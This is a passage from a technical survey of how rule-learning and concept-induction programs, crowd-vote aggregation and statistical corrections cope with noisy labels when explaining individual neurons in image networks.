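In the simplest version, a rule must fit every example, so a single wrong label can exclude the correct rule. Suppose a neuron detects crosswalks, and 50 crosswalk images activate it strongly. If the annotators forgot to label one of those crosswalks, "crosswalk" no longer fits every positive example, so the program rejects it. It might return "road" instead, or "crosswalk or umbrella" if the mislabeled image also shows an umbrella. If annotators miss 1% of crosswalks at random, the chance that all 50 images have the label is about 60%, but it drops to about one in a thousand if they miss 13%.

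### The rule with the fewest disagreements

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proposed choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. They assumed that one of the candidate rules is correct and that random error flips each example's positive or negative label with the same probability η, below one half.

Consider a rule that is wrong about a share d of inputs. It disagrees with an example if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and the label is wrong:

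disagreement rate = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

For the correct rule, d is zero, so it disagrees with a share η of the examples. Every other rule disagrees more often, so on average the noise doesn't change the order of the rules. With 13% noise, the correct rule disagrees with 13% of examples, and a rule that is wrong about 5% of inputs disagrees with 16.7%.

A small sample could still reverse that order by chance. Angluin and Laird proved that the chosen rule has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is

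m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

Here N is the number of candidate rules. An unacceptable rule's disagreement rate exceeds the correct rule's by at least ε(1 − 2η). With this many examples, it is unlikely that the correct rule's observed rate rises by half that difference or that any unacceptable rule's observed rate falls by as much.

The formula requires about 26,600 examples for 2 million candidate rules, 13% noise, and ε = δ = 0.05. With correct labels, about 350 would be enough. The 2024 neuron study by Dalal and colleagues, which searched a hierarchy of about 2 million classes, used 1,370 images.

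This comparison makes the study look worse than it should, because the formula is very pessimistic. The large number of candidates is only part of the reason, since even 1,000 candidates would require about 15,500 examples. Most of the excess comes from comparing each rule with a fixed threshold. Two rules can differ in their number of disagreements only because of images on which they give different answers. An unacceptable rule can therefore match or beat the correct one only if noise flips at least half of the labels on those images. Using this fact directly gives

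m ≥ ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))))

which is about 1,070 examples. Angluin and Laird also mention that Laird had found a better bound than theirs, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

So 1,370 images could be enough in principle, but neuron labeling fits the theorem's conditions poorly:

- **The allowed error is too large for rare concepts.** If a neuron fires on 1% of images, a rule that never applies is wrong only 1% of the time. Lowering ε to 0.5% raises the sharper estimate to about 10,700 examples.
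- **The examples are not a random sample.** Dalal and colleagues left out images with activations between 20% and 80% of the neuron's maximum, so a guarantee could cover only the very strong and very weak activations.
- **The correct rule may not be a candidate.** If no class in the hierarchy describes what the neuron detects, the search can only return the closest substitute.

The noise rate η doesn't have to be known in advance. The correct rule disagrees with a share η of the examples, so the lowest disagreement rate among all the rules is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with a guess of 1/4 as the upper limit for η and raises it to 3/8, 7/16 and so on until the data support the limit, drawing a larger sample each time. For a neuron, the lowest disagreement rate would also include any mismatch caused by a missing concept, so a high rate would not show that the labels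 are wrong.

Finding the best rule can also take too much computation. Angluin and Laird proved that minimizing disagreements is NP-complete even for rules that only join conditions with "and", so no known method is fast in every case. For such rules, they recommend checking one condition at a time. If "road" is a necessary condition, every image without a road is truly negative, so only a share η of those images should be labeled positive. If the share is clearly higher, "road" is not necessary and the program can drop it.

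### Learning from overall shares

Checking conditions this way uses proportions computed over many examples, so a single wrong label has little influence. Kearns generalized this idea in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998). A statistical query returns the approximate probability of an event, such as an image being positive and showing a crosswalk. Kearns proved that if a program can efficiently learn a class of rules from such queries, then a program can also learn that class efficiently when random noise flips the labels at any rate below one half.

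The proof shows how to recover the true probability from noisy examples. For the crosswalk query, the formula simplifies to

true share = (observed share − η × share of images with a crosswalk) / (1 − 2η)

For example, the crosswalk neuron fires on 80 of the 100 crosswalk images in a set of 10,000. If noise flips 13% of the activation labels, about 72.2 crosswalk images have a positive label: 69.6 of the original 80, plus 2.6 of the other 20. The formula gives (72.2 − 13)/0.74 = 80.

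Many learning programs need only small changes to work this way. Kearns describes an earlier method for learning rules whose conditions are joined by "and". It has the same perfect-fit problem, because it removes a condition as soon as one positive example violates it. Kearns's version estimates how often positive examples violate each condition and removes only the conditions they violate often. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible conditions, which is encouraging for a vocabulary of 2 million classes, but it also grows with the cube of the number of conditions in the rule.

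Parity rules, such as "an odd number of these ten objects is present", are the one notable exception among the common classes of rules. They are easy to learn from correct labels, but Kearns proved that no algorithm can learn them efficiently from statistical queries alone. This exception matters little here because nobody is likely to propose a parity rule as the description of a neuron.

### Errors that are not random

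The guarantees are much weaker when errors can take any form. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an adversary who can replace a share β of the examples with anything. They proved that no method can reliably reach an error rate of ε unless β is below

ε / (1 + ε)

Learning a rule to 90% accuracy requires that fewer than about 9% of the examples be bad, however many examples there are. The proof uses two rules that differ only on rare inputs. The adversary adds fake examples of these inputs until they are as common as the genuine ones. This happens when β = (1 − β)ε, where β is the fraction of bad examples and ε is the allowed error rate, here 10%. The data then look the same whichever rule is correct. Choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples is safe when β is up to about a quarter of ε, or 2.5% here.

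Kearns and Li also found that negative examples are very useful when labels are noisy. With both positive and negative examples, a program can tolerate random errors at rates close to one half. With only positive examples, the rate it can tolerate is below ε/(1 + ε) for most classes of rules, even if the errors are random. This is a reason to be wary of describing a neuron from its most activating images alone.

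Real labeling errors probably fall between these extremes, because nobody is trying to mislead the program but the errors aren't evenly spread. Angluin and Laird give an example of how uneven errors can lead to the wrong rule. Suppose 10% of inputs are of type a and 90% are of type b, and the correct rule covers both. The labels are wrong for 60% of type a and 48% of type b. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of examples, while the rule "only b" disagrees with 47.2%. A program that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements would therefore choose the wrong one, even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong.

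This can happen only if some kind of input has an error rate above one half. Otherwise, the correct rule still has the fewest disagreements with the labels on average. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey by Diochnos (2026), similarly shows that learning with an adversary who can change only labels, not inputs, is no harder statistically than learning with random label noise. But for neurons, an error rate above one half on some kind of input is quite possible. Suppose averaging each neuron's activations over the image puts every small, distant crosswalk below the threshold. The error rate for that kind of image is then 100%.

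### Wrong examples and wrong background facts

These theorems are about errors in an example's positive or negative label, which in concept induction comes from the neuron's activation. Most of the errors discussed so far for images, such as a crosswalk that annotators overlooked, are instead errors in the background facts. The type of error greatly affects which rule is selected.

Suppose the crosswalk neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 images, and 13% of labels are wrong. The table gives the average number of disagreements for three descriptions, depending on which labels the errors affect.

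| Description | Correct labels | 13% of activation labels flipped | 13% of each concept's labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "crosswalk" | 40 | 1,330 | 1,330 |
| "traffic light" | 74 | 1,355 | 1,355 |
| A description that never applies | 100 | 1,374 | 100 |

When the activation labels are wrong, the same errors affect every description. "Crosswalk" and "traffic light" differ on only 70 images, so chance would put "traffic light" ahead less than once in 10,000 times. When the concept labels are wrong, each concept has its own errors across all 10,000 images, and "traffic light" comes out ahead about 30% of the time, even though the average numbers are the same.

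The description that never applies does even better, because it uses no concept labels that could be wrong. It beats "crosswalk" once annotators flip about 0.6% of the labels. The earlier calculation with 13% noise should be interpreted with some care, because the 13% came from crowd workers' judgments about concepts, not from errors in activation labels.

Angluin and Laird mention an early experiment by Quinlan that seems to suggest the opposite. In it, errors in class labels generally did more harm than errors in the attributes describing the examples. But the harm from an attribute error depended on how important the attribute was to the rule, and a neuron's description often depends on a single concept.

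### ECII and its coverage score

The neuron studies by Dalal's group mostly used ECII, the fast concept induction program by Sarker and Hitzler. Its speed comes from calling a logical reasoner only once, before the search begins. The search then has four steps:

1. The reasoner works out every class to which each object in the images belongs.
2. ECII builds short conditions from at most three classes, such as "furniture but not a chair or a table", and keeps the 50 most accurate ones.
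3. It joins up to three of these conditions with "or" and again keeps the most accurate combinations.
4. It assembles complete descriptions of images and ranks them by accuracy. If two are equally accurate, the shorter one ranks higher.

Dalal and colleagues call the final score coverage:

coverage = (positive examples that fit + negative examples that do not fit) / all examples

Coverage is ordinary accuracy on the chosen images, so a wrong label lowers the right description's score only slightly and doesn't rule that description out. Accuracy still separates descriptions poorly when most of the examples are negative. Suppose there are 50 positive and 950 negative examples, and "crosswalk" fits 45 of the positives and 5 of the negatives. Its coverage is 0.990. If annotators had missed half of the crosswalks, its coverage would still be about 0.97, and a description that never applies would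 get 0.95.

In the study by Dalal and colleagues, ECII's best description for neuron 1 was "cross_walk", and its third-best was "bushes, bush", with a coverage of 0.993. Only 48% of the web images found with "bushes, bush" activated the neuron, compared with 89% for "cross_walk". The coverage of the two descriptions differs by at most about ten of the 1,370 images, so a few wrong labels could have changed their order.

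A default setting in ECII can also bring back the perfect-fit problem. It deletes any class that appears in both positive and negative examples, so a single crosswalk label on a negative image would remove "crosswalk" from the search. The neuron studies probably did not use this setting, because they report very common classes. For example, *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) lists "table", "floor" and "window" for one neuron, which must appear in many of the negative images too.

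The 2023 study also compared three ways of dividing the images:

| Positive examples | Negative examples | Images left out |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of the neuron's maximum | Below 50% | None |
| At least 50% of the maximum | Zero activation | Those in between |
| Any activation | Zero activation | None |

Leaving out the images in the middle should reduce label errors, because images near a cutoff are the most likely to be on the wrong side of it. The researchers also pooled the concepts from ECII's 50 best descriptions instead of using only the top one. Pooling makes the result less sensitive to any one wrong label, but can also make it vague. One neuron ended up with 15 concepts, including "arm", "ceiling", "lamp" and "painting".

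### DL-Learner's noise setting

DL-Learner, an older concept induction program, starts from a description that fits everything and narrows it step by step. It calls a reasoner to test each candidate, which is more thorough than ECII's method but much slower. Sarker and Hitzler compared the two programs on four problems made from ADE20K. The table shows the accuracy of each program's descriptions, measured with a full reasoner.

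| Size of the knowledge base (statements) | DL-Learner, accuracy | DL-Learner, seconds | ECII, accuracy | ECII, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,714 | 0.93 | 577 | 0.42 | 2 |
| 7,300 | 1.00 | 983 | 0.67 | 21 |
| 12,193 | 0.38 | 4,500 (time limit) | 0.94 | 51 |
| 47,468 | 0.38 | 4,500 (time limit) | Too large to check | 116 |

On the two large problems, DL-Learner found only a trivial description that fitted every image. On the two small ones, ECII was far less accurate than DL-Learner. ECII's approximate scores for its descriptions were 0.74 and 0.85, but the true values were 0.42 and 0.67. A high ECII score can therefore be wrong because of shortcuts in the reasoning, even if all the labels are correct.

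DL-Learner has a setting for the expected percentage of noise, which determines how many positive examples a description may miss. Narrowing a description never makes it fit more images, so once a description misses too many positive examples, the program can discard it and everything narrower. With 50 positive examples and a setting of 10%, a description may miss five. If annotators overlook 13% of crosswalks, "crosswalk" will miss 6.5 on average, so the program will often discard the right answer. A setting that is too high is less risky because it mainly slows the search.

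This cutoff deals only with missed positive examples. False labels on negative images lower a description's accuracy without eliminating the description. Sarker and Hitzler did not add wrong labels to their test problems, so their results don't show which program tolerates them better.

### Trading rule length against errors

Popper is an inductive logic programming system, which means it learns logical rules from examples and background facts. If a rule misses a positive example, every narrower rule will miss it too, so Popper excludes those rules. If a rule fits a negative example, every broader rule will fit it too, so Popper excludes those. This makes the search efficient when the labels are correct, but one mislabeled example can exclude the right rule.

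*Noisy Popper*, a version described in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022), relaxes these exclusions and can at any time return the best rule it has found. In experiments on noisy datasets, it generalized better on average than the original. On clean datasets, it generalized equally well but ran less efficiently.

Some of its improvements use the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the explanation that gives the shortest total description of the rule and its errors. MaxSynth, a related program, applies this principle with a simple cost, according to *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025):

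cost = program size + negative examples that fit + positive examples that do not fit

MaxSynth generates small rules, combines them and uses an optimization program to find the combination with the lowest sum of its size and the number of examples it misclassifies. Size is the number of logical statements in the rules. For example, "If an image shows a crosswalk, the neuron fires" contains two.

Suppose there are 50 positive and 50 negative examples, and the annotators missed the crosswalk in four positive images and put a false crosswalk label on one negative image. To fit all the examples, the program could add four rules, each for an object that appears in just one of those four images, such as an umbrella. It could also exclude the mislabeled negative image by adding a road to the original crosswalk rule as a requirement.

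| Program | Size | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| "crosswalk" | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| "crosswalk and road", plus four rules for single images | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The program chooses the short rule and treats the five examples that don't fit it as noise. An extra rule of size two is worthwhile only if it removes more than two errors.

That protects against scattered errors but not against repeated ones. Suppose a faulty match between an annotation and a class removes the "crosswalk" label from 40 positive images, all of which have the label "street light". Adding a rule for street lights increases the length penalty by two and could remove 40 errors, so MaxSynth would add it, and the neuron would appear to detect street lights as well as crosswalks. The length penalty also has less effect in larger datasets, because the same mistake affects more images while the penalty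 for the extra rule stays the same.

Counting errors can be more robust to missing labels than IoU. When annotators miss 30% of the crosswalks in the 10,000 images but no traffic lights, IoU is highest for "crosswalk or traffic light". MaxSynth would correctly choose "crosswalk", because it minimizes a score that is 60 for "crosswalk", 76 for "traffic light" and 78 for the combination. "Traffic light" would score lower than "crosswalk" only after annotators had missed about 57% of the crosswalks. But a modest number of false labels would still give the empty program the lowest score, as in the earlier comparison.

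The balance between positive and negative examples affects most of these programs. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) presents a system that is less sensitive to this balance and lets users specify how much noise they expect. It also returns rules with probabilities, which seem a better fit for a neuron that fires on most crosswalks but not all. Specifying the noise could help a researcher who has already checked some of the labels, though the learned rules would then depend partly on the researcher's estimate.

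### Weighted examples

Programs in the ILASP family let each example have its own penalty. They minimize the length of the rules plus the penalties of the examples the rules fail to explain. *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026) uses FastLAS2, a recent member of this family, to learn rules that explain weather reports.

Penalties are useful when some labels are more certain than others. Suppose five crowd workers judge each image, and the penalty is the majority's votes minus the minority's. A unanimous image has a penalty of 5, and an image with a 3–2 vote has a penalty of 1. A rule that fails on four images with 3–2 votes then has a total penalty of 4, while an equally long rule that fails on one unanimous image has a penalty of 5, so the first rule is better. A program that only counted errors would choose the second.

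In FastLAS2, each example can also include its own background facts. A researcher could therefore put an image's annotations in its example and lower that example's penalty when the annotations are doubtful. This would reduce the influence of images with unreliable annotations, but it would not correct the annotations.

How to set one penalty is less clear when several uncertain facts affect an example. If a vision model gives a probability of 0.9 to "crosswalk" and 0.8 to "road", the confidence that both are present could be the product, 0.72, or the smaller value, 0.8. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes earlier work with ILASP that combines probabilities in ways like these. The paper's own method learns reward machines, which are small diagrams of the steps in a task an AI agent has to complete. It draws samples and gives them all the same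 penalty.

The same paper describes a problem that arises when an agent stays in one place and keeps receiving the same noisy label. A program that treats each repetition as new evidence becomes more confident without learning anything. Near-duplicate photographs could have the same effect in a probing dataset, since a labeler that makes a mistake on one will often make it on the others. Giving a group of near-duplicates the weight of a single image would limit the damage.

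### Differentiable rule learning

Differentiable rule learners, such as ∂ILP, give each candidate rule a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjust the weights to reduce the prediction error, much as one trains a neural network. They wait until training ends to discard the rules with low weights.

A wrong example only shifts a weight slightly. Suppose a rule applies to 100 images that should all be positive, but 13 of them have a negative label. With the usual loss function, the best weight w minimizes

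−87 ln(w) − 13 ln(1 − w)

which gives w = 0.87. Rounding this to 1 recovers the correct rule, and the gap gives a rough idea of the noise. But the method has no special protection against errors that favor one concept, because the weights follow whatever pattern the labels contain.

The number of candidates is probably the greater obstacle for neuron labeling. The program has to keep a weight for every candidate, and 2 million classes can form about 2 trillion pairs. A researcher would have to shorten the list first, for example to the classes that occur in the positive images, but this could remove the right concept if its labels are missing. Adjusting the weights gradually can also lead to a good but not optimal set of rules, so two runs may give different explanations.

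### Missing facts and AMIE

All these learners need a way to interpret missing labels. ECII treats anything unlabelled as absent, as did the reasoner that Dalal and colleagues used with DL-Learner in their study of agricultural networks.

AMIE, a program that finds rules in large knowledge bases, handles missing facts differently. Suppose the rule "people live where their spouses live" makes 100 predictions. The knowledge base confirms 60, lists a different home for 10 people and lists no home for the other 30. If every unconfirmed prediction counts as wrong, the rule's confidence is 60%. AMIE instead assumes that if the knowledge base lists at least one home for a person, it lists all of them (the partial-completeness assumption). It therefore counts the 10 people with a different home against the rule and leaves out the 30 with no listed home, which raises the rule's confidence to 60/70,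 or 86%.

The assumption works well for relations that usually have one value, such as a birthplace, because a known value rules out the others. It works poorly for the objects in an image. Suppose the crosswalk neuron fires on 80 images of crosswalks and 20 of blinds and staircases, and annotators missed the crosswalk in 20 of the 80. The rule "images that activate the neuron contain a crosswalk" should have a confidence of 80%, but only 60 of the 100 images have the "crosswalk" label. Nearly every image will have some label, such as "car" or "wall", so AMIE would treat the lists of objects as complete and calculate a confidence of 60%, the same as if it had made no allowance for missing facts.

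A narrower version would assume completeness only within a group of related objects. For example, if annotators labeled at least one road marking in an image, the program would treat that image's road-marking labels as complete. This would correctly leave out the 20 missed crosswalks if those images had no other road markings labeled. But it would also leave out the blinds and staircases, which have no road markings. The confidence would then be 60/60, or 100%, because the calculation would exclude the evidence that the neuron responds to something else.

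The assumption works better for labels that exclude each other, such as the type of scene. If an image has the label "kitchen", it is usually safe to conclude that it isn't a street, and the program can leave out images with no scene label. For objects, a record of what annotators looked for would be more useful. A label meaning "checked, no crosswalk" would let the program distinguish a true absence from an omission.

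### Use on neuron activations

Of these programs, researchers have clearly applied only ECII and DL-Learner to individual neurons. In the agricultural study by Dalal and colleagues, DL-Learner handled far more neurons than ECII did in the scene network. The researchers limited each search to 60 seconds and kept only the most accurate description. About 77,000 of the 105,000 searches returned a description. The paper's account of the method doesn't mention a noise setting.

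The evidence for Popper, MaxSynth, ILASP, differentiable learners and AMIE comes from other kinds of data, such as standard logic problems, weather reports and knowledge bases. Their ways of handling noise should in principle work for neurons too, but good results on other data are only weak evidence that they would work well, because neuron labeling combines rare concepts, a huge vocabulary and errors in the background facts.

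A language model can also learn such rules. In a 2024 study, Dalal and colleagues gave GPT-4 the object labels of each neuron's positive images and asked what distinguished them from the negative ones. To keep the prompt short, they included only one negative image for each of the ten kinds of scene. Tests on new images supported 12 distinct labels from GPT-4 and 19 from concept induction. With so few negative examples, a single mislabeled one could strongly affect the result, and GPT-4 has no explicit setting for how much noise to expect.

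A direct test of noise tolerance would take fairly little computing time. A researcher could corrupt the activation labels and the image annotations separately, at several error rates, and record how often each program still returns its original description. Testing 64 neurons at five error rates, with ten repetitions each, would take 3,200 searches for each kind of error. At the 21 to 116 seconds that ECII needed for the ADE20K problems with more than 7,000 statements, each set of 3,200 searches would take about 19 to 103 hours on one computer.

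## Repairing labels and correcting scores

A researcher who can measure how often labels are wrong can either improve the labels or keep them and adjust the score for the expected errors. Oikarinen and colleagues tested ways to choose images and combine crowd workers' votes on neuron explanations. Most of the evidence for the other methods comes from ordinary datasets, simulations and language models that judge chatbot replies.

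### How often crowd workers are wrong

The 13% error rate for crowd workers comes from an early version of the crowd study. The final version, *Beyond Top Activations*, reports a rate of about 23%. In its validation test, nine workers judged 600 images for each of 10 neurons, and the researchers compared their answers with ImageNet's labels.

With the new figure of 23% of labels flipped, the crosswalk neuron's correlation under single votes falls from 0.80 to 0.10, rather than to 0.17. But if three workers each mislabel 23% of images and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is wrong on about 13% of images, so calculations that assume 13% noise are still about right for a majority of three.

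Better raters would probably help. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the crowd workers scored 0.40, while three of the researchers scored 0.77 on a sample of the same images.

### Choosing which images to label

Random sampling wastes most of the workers' effort when a concept is rare. The crosswalk neuron does not fire on 9,900 images, only 20 of which show a crosswalk. A random sample of 500 of these images would contain one crosswalk on average. About 35% of such samples would contain none, and the neuron would then appear to fire on every crosswalk. If the sample contained three, the estimate of P(active | concept) would be 0.57 instead of the true 0.80.

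The crowd study therefore favors images that affect the correlation most. The ideal chance of selecting an image is proportional to

|activation − average activation| × |label − average label|

The true labels are unknown at this stage, so the researchers substitute predictions from SigLIP, the vision-language model. They draw 80% of the sample using these predictions and 20% at random, then weight each image to correct for the uneven selection. The random part ensures that every image can be selected. It also caps each image's weight at five times what it would be in a purely random sample, which limits the effect of any one false label.

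Using SigLIP to guide the sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. In a simulation with correct labels and 180 images per neuron, the average error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognized almost perfectly. For concepts on which SigLIP did little better than guessing, the error was still 27%. Poor recognition makes the sampling less efficient, but the weighting keeps it from biasing the score.

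### Combining several votes

A majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. The crowd study's alternative uses Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that the concept is present, given the votes. If every worker is wrong with probability η and the mistakes are independent, then

odds after the votes = odds before × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes votes − no votes)

With 13% error, each "yes" vote multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.87/0.13, or 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same number. A concept in 1% of images starts with odds of 1 to 99. Two "yes" votes out of three amount to one net "yes", which raises the odds to 6.7 to 99, a 6% chance. Three out of three raise them to 300 to 99, or 75%. With 23% error, the same votes give chances of 3% and 27%.

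A two-to-one vote that a rare concept is present is therefore nearly always wrong. The table shows the effect for the crosswalk neuron, whose true correlation is 0.80.

| Label given to each image | Correlation, 13% error | Correlation, 23% error |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's vote | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Majority of three | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| "Yes" only if all three agree | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Chance calculated with Bayes' rule | 0.57 | 0.29 |

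Most of the improvement comes from giving little weight to split votes. Requiring a unanimous vote works almost as well as Bayes' rule in this example. For a common concept, however, it would discard many correct labels, whereas Bayes' rule adjusts to the starting odds.

The researchers tried two starting points. One was a 5% chance for every image, and values from 2% to 20% worked about equally well. The other was SigLIP's estimate for each image, which gave the lowest error in simulations.

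The formula is overconfident when workers share a misconception. Three "yes" votes then carry no more information than one, and the chance is 6% rather than 75%. The researchers also tested a version that estimates a separate error rate for each image, but it did slightly worse, possibly because nine votes are too few to estimate how hard an image is.

### What the crowd study cost and found

Each judgment cost $0.004, so 180 images with three workers each came to $2.16 per explanation. The main study spent $2,160 to score 1,000 explanations, which five methods produced for 100 neurons in each of two image networks. Reaching the same accuracy with random images and majority votes would have cost about $90,000. The validation test suggests that a single explanation's correlation is still off by 20% to 25% on average.

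Linear Explanations, a method that fits the whole range of a neuron's activations, came first on both networks however the researchers combined the votes. But when they gave every image the same starting chance, its lead over CLIP-Dissect, a simpler method, was not statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 and 0.43). The lead was significant (p = 0.002 and 0.004) only when the researchers took the starting chances from SigLIP. This may have favored Linear Explanations, which had used SigLIP to choose its explanations.

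On a small budget, paying for human judgments may not be worthwhile. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human judgments per explanation, or as 100 judgments combined with SigLIP's estimates. Human judgments alone were best only above about 1,000. These figures apply to concepts in ImageNet photographs and would probably differ for concepts that SigLIP recognizes poorly.

### Finding suspect labels

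When a dataset already has labels, checking the most suspicious ones is cheaper than collecting new votes for every image. Northcutt and colleagues chose which labels to check in their ten test sets with confident learning, which works as follows:

1. Divide the data into parts and train a classifier several times, leaving out a different part each time. Every example then has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
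2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples with its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign an example to a class if its predicted probability reaches that class's threshold. If it reaches more than one, choose the most probable class. If it reaches none, leave the example out.
4. Count the examples for each combination of given label and assigned class. Those whose two classes differ are the suspects.
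5. Scale the counts to match the number of examples with each label. The result estimates how often annotators confuse one class with another.

Suppose the threshold is 0.70 for "crosswalk" and 0.97 for "no crosswalk". An unlabeled image with a crosswalk probability of 0.75 is a suspected omission. A labeled image with a crosswalk probability of 0.02 is a suspected false label, because its probability of "no crosswalk" is 0.98. An image with a crosswalk probability of 0.40 reaches neither threshold, so the method does not flag it.

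Using averages as thresholds helps when many labels are missing. If annotators missed half of the crosswalks at random, the classifier learns to give even an obvious crosswalk a probability of about 0.5. A fixed cutoff of 0.7 would find none of the missed crosswalks, but the average probability for labeled crosswalks also drops to about 0.5, so many of the missed ones reach that threshold.

The method assumes that errors depend only on an example's true class. This assumption fails if annotators mainly miss worn crosswalks. A classifier trained on their labels learns that worn crosswalks are not crosswalks, so its predictions agree with the wrong labels and don't reveal the errors.

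A label flagged as wrong may be correct. Crowd workers confirmed errors in just over half of the ImageNet images that an algorithm flagged, so changing all the flagged labels automatically would have introduced many new mistakes.

### When corrections favor the explanation

Confident learning carries a particular risk for neuron explanations, because its classifier may rely on the neuron being explained. Suppose every crosswalk label is correct, and the classifier takes its input from the network that contains the crosswalk neuron. It could flag the 20 blinds and staircases that activate the neuron as unlabeled crosswalks, and the 20 faded crosswalks that don't activate it as wrongly labeled. Accepting these 40 changes would raise the explanation's IoU from 0.67 to 1, but only because the new labels would copy the neuron's activations.

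Human review reduces the risk, but reviewing only the images where label and neuron disagree still biases the result. Suppose annotators missed one crosswalk in five, at the same rate whether or not the neuron fires, which lowers the IoU from its true value of 0.67 to 0.55. A careful reviewer checks the 52 images where label and neuron disagree and restores 16 missing labels. This raises the IoU to 0.69, slightly above the true value, because the other four missed crosswalks are in images where the neuron is silent. Label and neuron agree on those images, so the reviewer never checks them.

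The bias is small in this case but would grow with the number of such errors. It can also change which explanation scores highest if the reviewer repairs labels only for the leading candidate. A safer procedure is to flag labels with a classifier unrelated to the network, hide the activations from reviewers, include a random sample of images where the label and neuron agree, and treat every candidate the same way.

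### Correcting a rate for known errors

Sometimes the researcher needs only a rate, such as P(concept | active), and can correct it without finding out which labels are wrong. Rearranging the earlier formula for independent errors gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for the true rate gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

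true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction has the same form as Kearns's correction for noisy activation labels. With a 13% error rate, it restores the crosswalk neuron's P(concept | active) from the observed 0.72 to 0.80.

The correction makes the estimate noisier. If the error rates are known exactly, the numerator has the same variance as the observed rate, and dividing by the denominator D multiplies that variance by 1/D².

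| Sensitivity and specificity | Denominator | Standard error multiplied by | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 87% | 0.74 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 5 | 25 |

At 50%, the labels are pure guesswork and the formula divides by zero.

The formula becomes unreliable for rare concepts well before that point. In the full set of 10,000 images, labelers with 13% error mark 13.74% as crosswalks. With the true specificity of 87%, the formula correctly returns 1%. With an estimate of 88%, it returns 2.3%, and with 86%, it returns a negative number. Measuring the specificity to within one percentage point requires checking about 4,300 images that have no crosswalk.

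A correlation score has the same weakness. Independent errors multiply it by a known factor, so dividing by that factor should recover the true value. For the crosswalk neuron, 0.17/0.21 gives 0.80 again. If the specificity is wrongly set to 88%, the factor becomes 0.33 and the corrected correlation is only 0.52. For a rare concept, reducing the number of false labels is usually more worthwhile than correcting for them.

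### Intervals that allow for uncertain error rates

In practice, sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of checked answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the interval around a corrected rate. Their variance is

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here r is the observed rate among n labels from the judge, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ checked positives, and q₀ is the specificity estimated from m₀ checked negatives. The interval calculation also adds one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each group of checked answers, so that a small, error-free sample doesn't make the judge look perfect.

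In the crosswalk example, the standard error would be about 0.5 percentage points if the error rates were known exactly. If the specificity is estimated from 1,000 checked images, the standard error is 1.5 points, which is larger than the true rate of 1%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, so most checks should go to images without a crosswalk. Lee and colleagues recommend first checking at least a few examples of each kind, then dividing the remaining checks to make the interval as short as possible.

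In simulations, the judge had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. With 1,000 judged answers and 200 checked ones, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbot replies, the correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots tested. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate similar systems.

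Researchers could also estimate the true rate from the checked answers alone, treating them as an ordinary random sample. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate is more precise than this simpler one, assuming unlimited labels from the automated labeler. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. At 87%, the correction is better only for true rates between 29% and 71%. For a concept in 1% of images, the labeler would have to be right more than 99% of the time. None of the seven language models they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human answers alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

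### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines many cheap labels with a small checked sample, but it measures the labeler's average error directly:

estimate = average of all cheap labels + average of (checked answer − cheap label) in the checked sample

Suppose the labeler marks 13.74% of the 10,000 images as crosswalks. A person checks 500 random images and finds five crosswalks, but the labeler had marked 69 in the same sample. The correction is (5 − 69)/500, or −12.8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 0.94%.

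This version can give a less precise estimate than the checked answers alone. In the example, its standard error is 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for the 500 checked answers, because the many false labels add noise. Newer versions multiply the labeler's labels by a weight in both parts of the formula. The weight is close to 1 for an accurate labeler and close to 0 for a poor one, so with a poor labeler the estimate relies almost entirely on the checked answers.

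With the best weight, the checked sample is worth as much as a larger one of size

checked answers / (1 − ρ² × (1 − checked answers/all answers))

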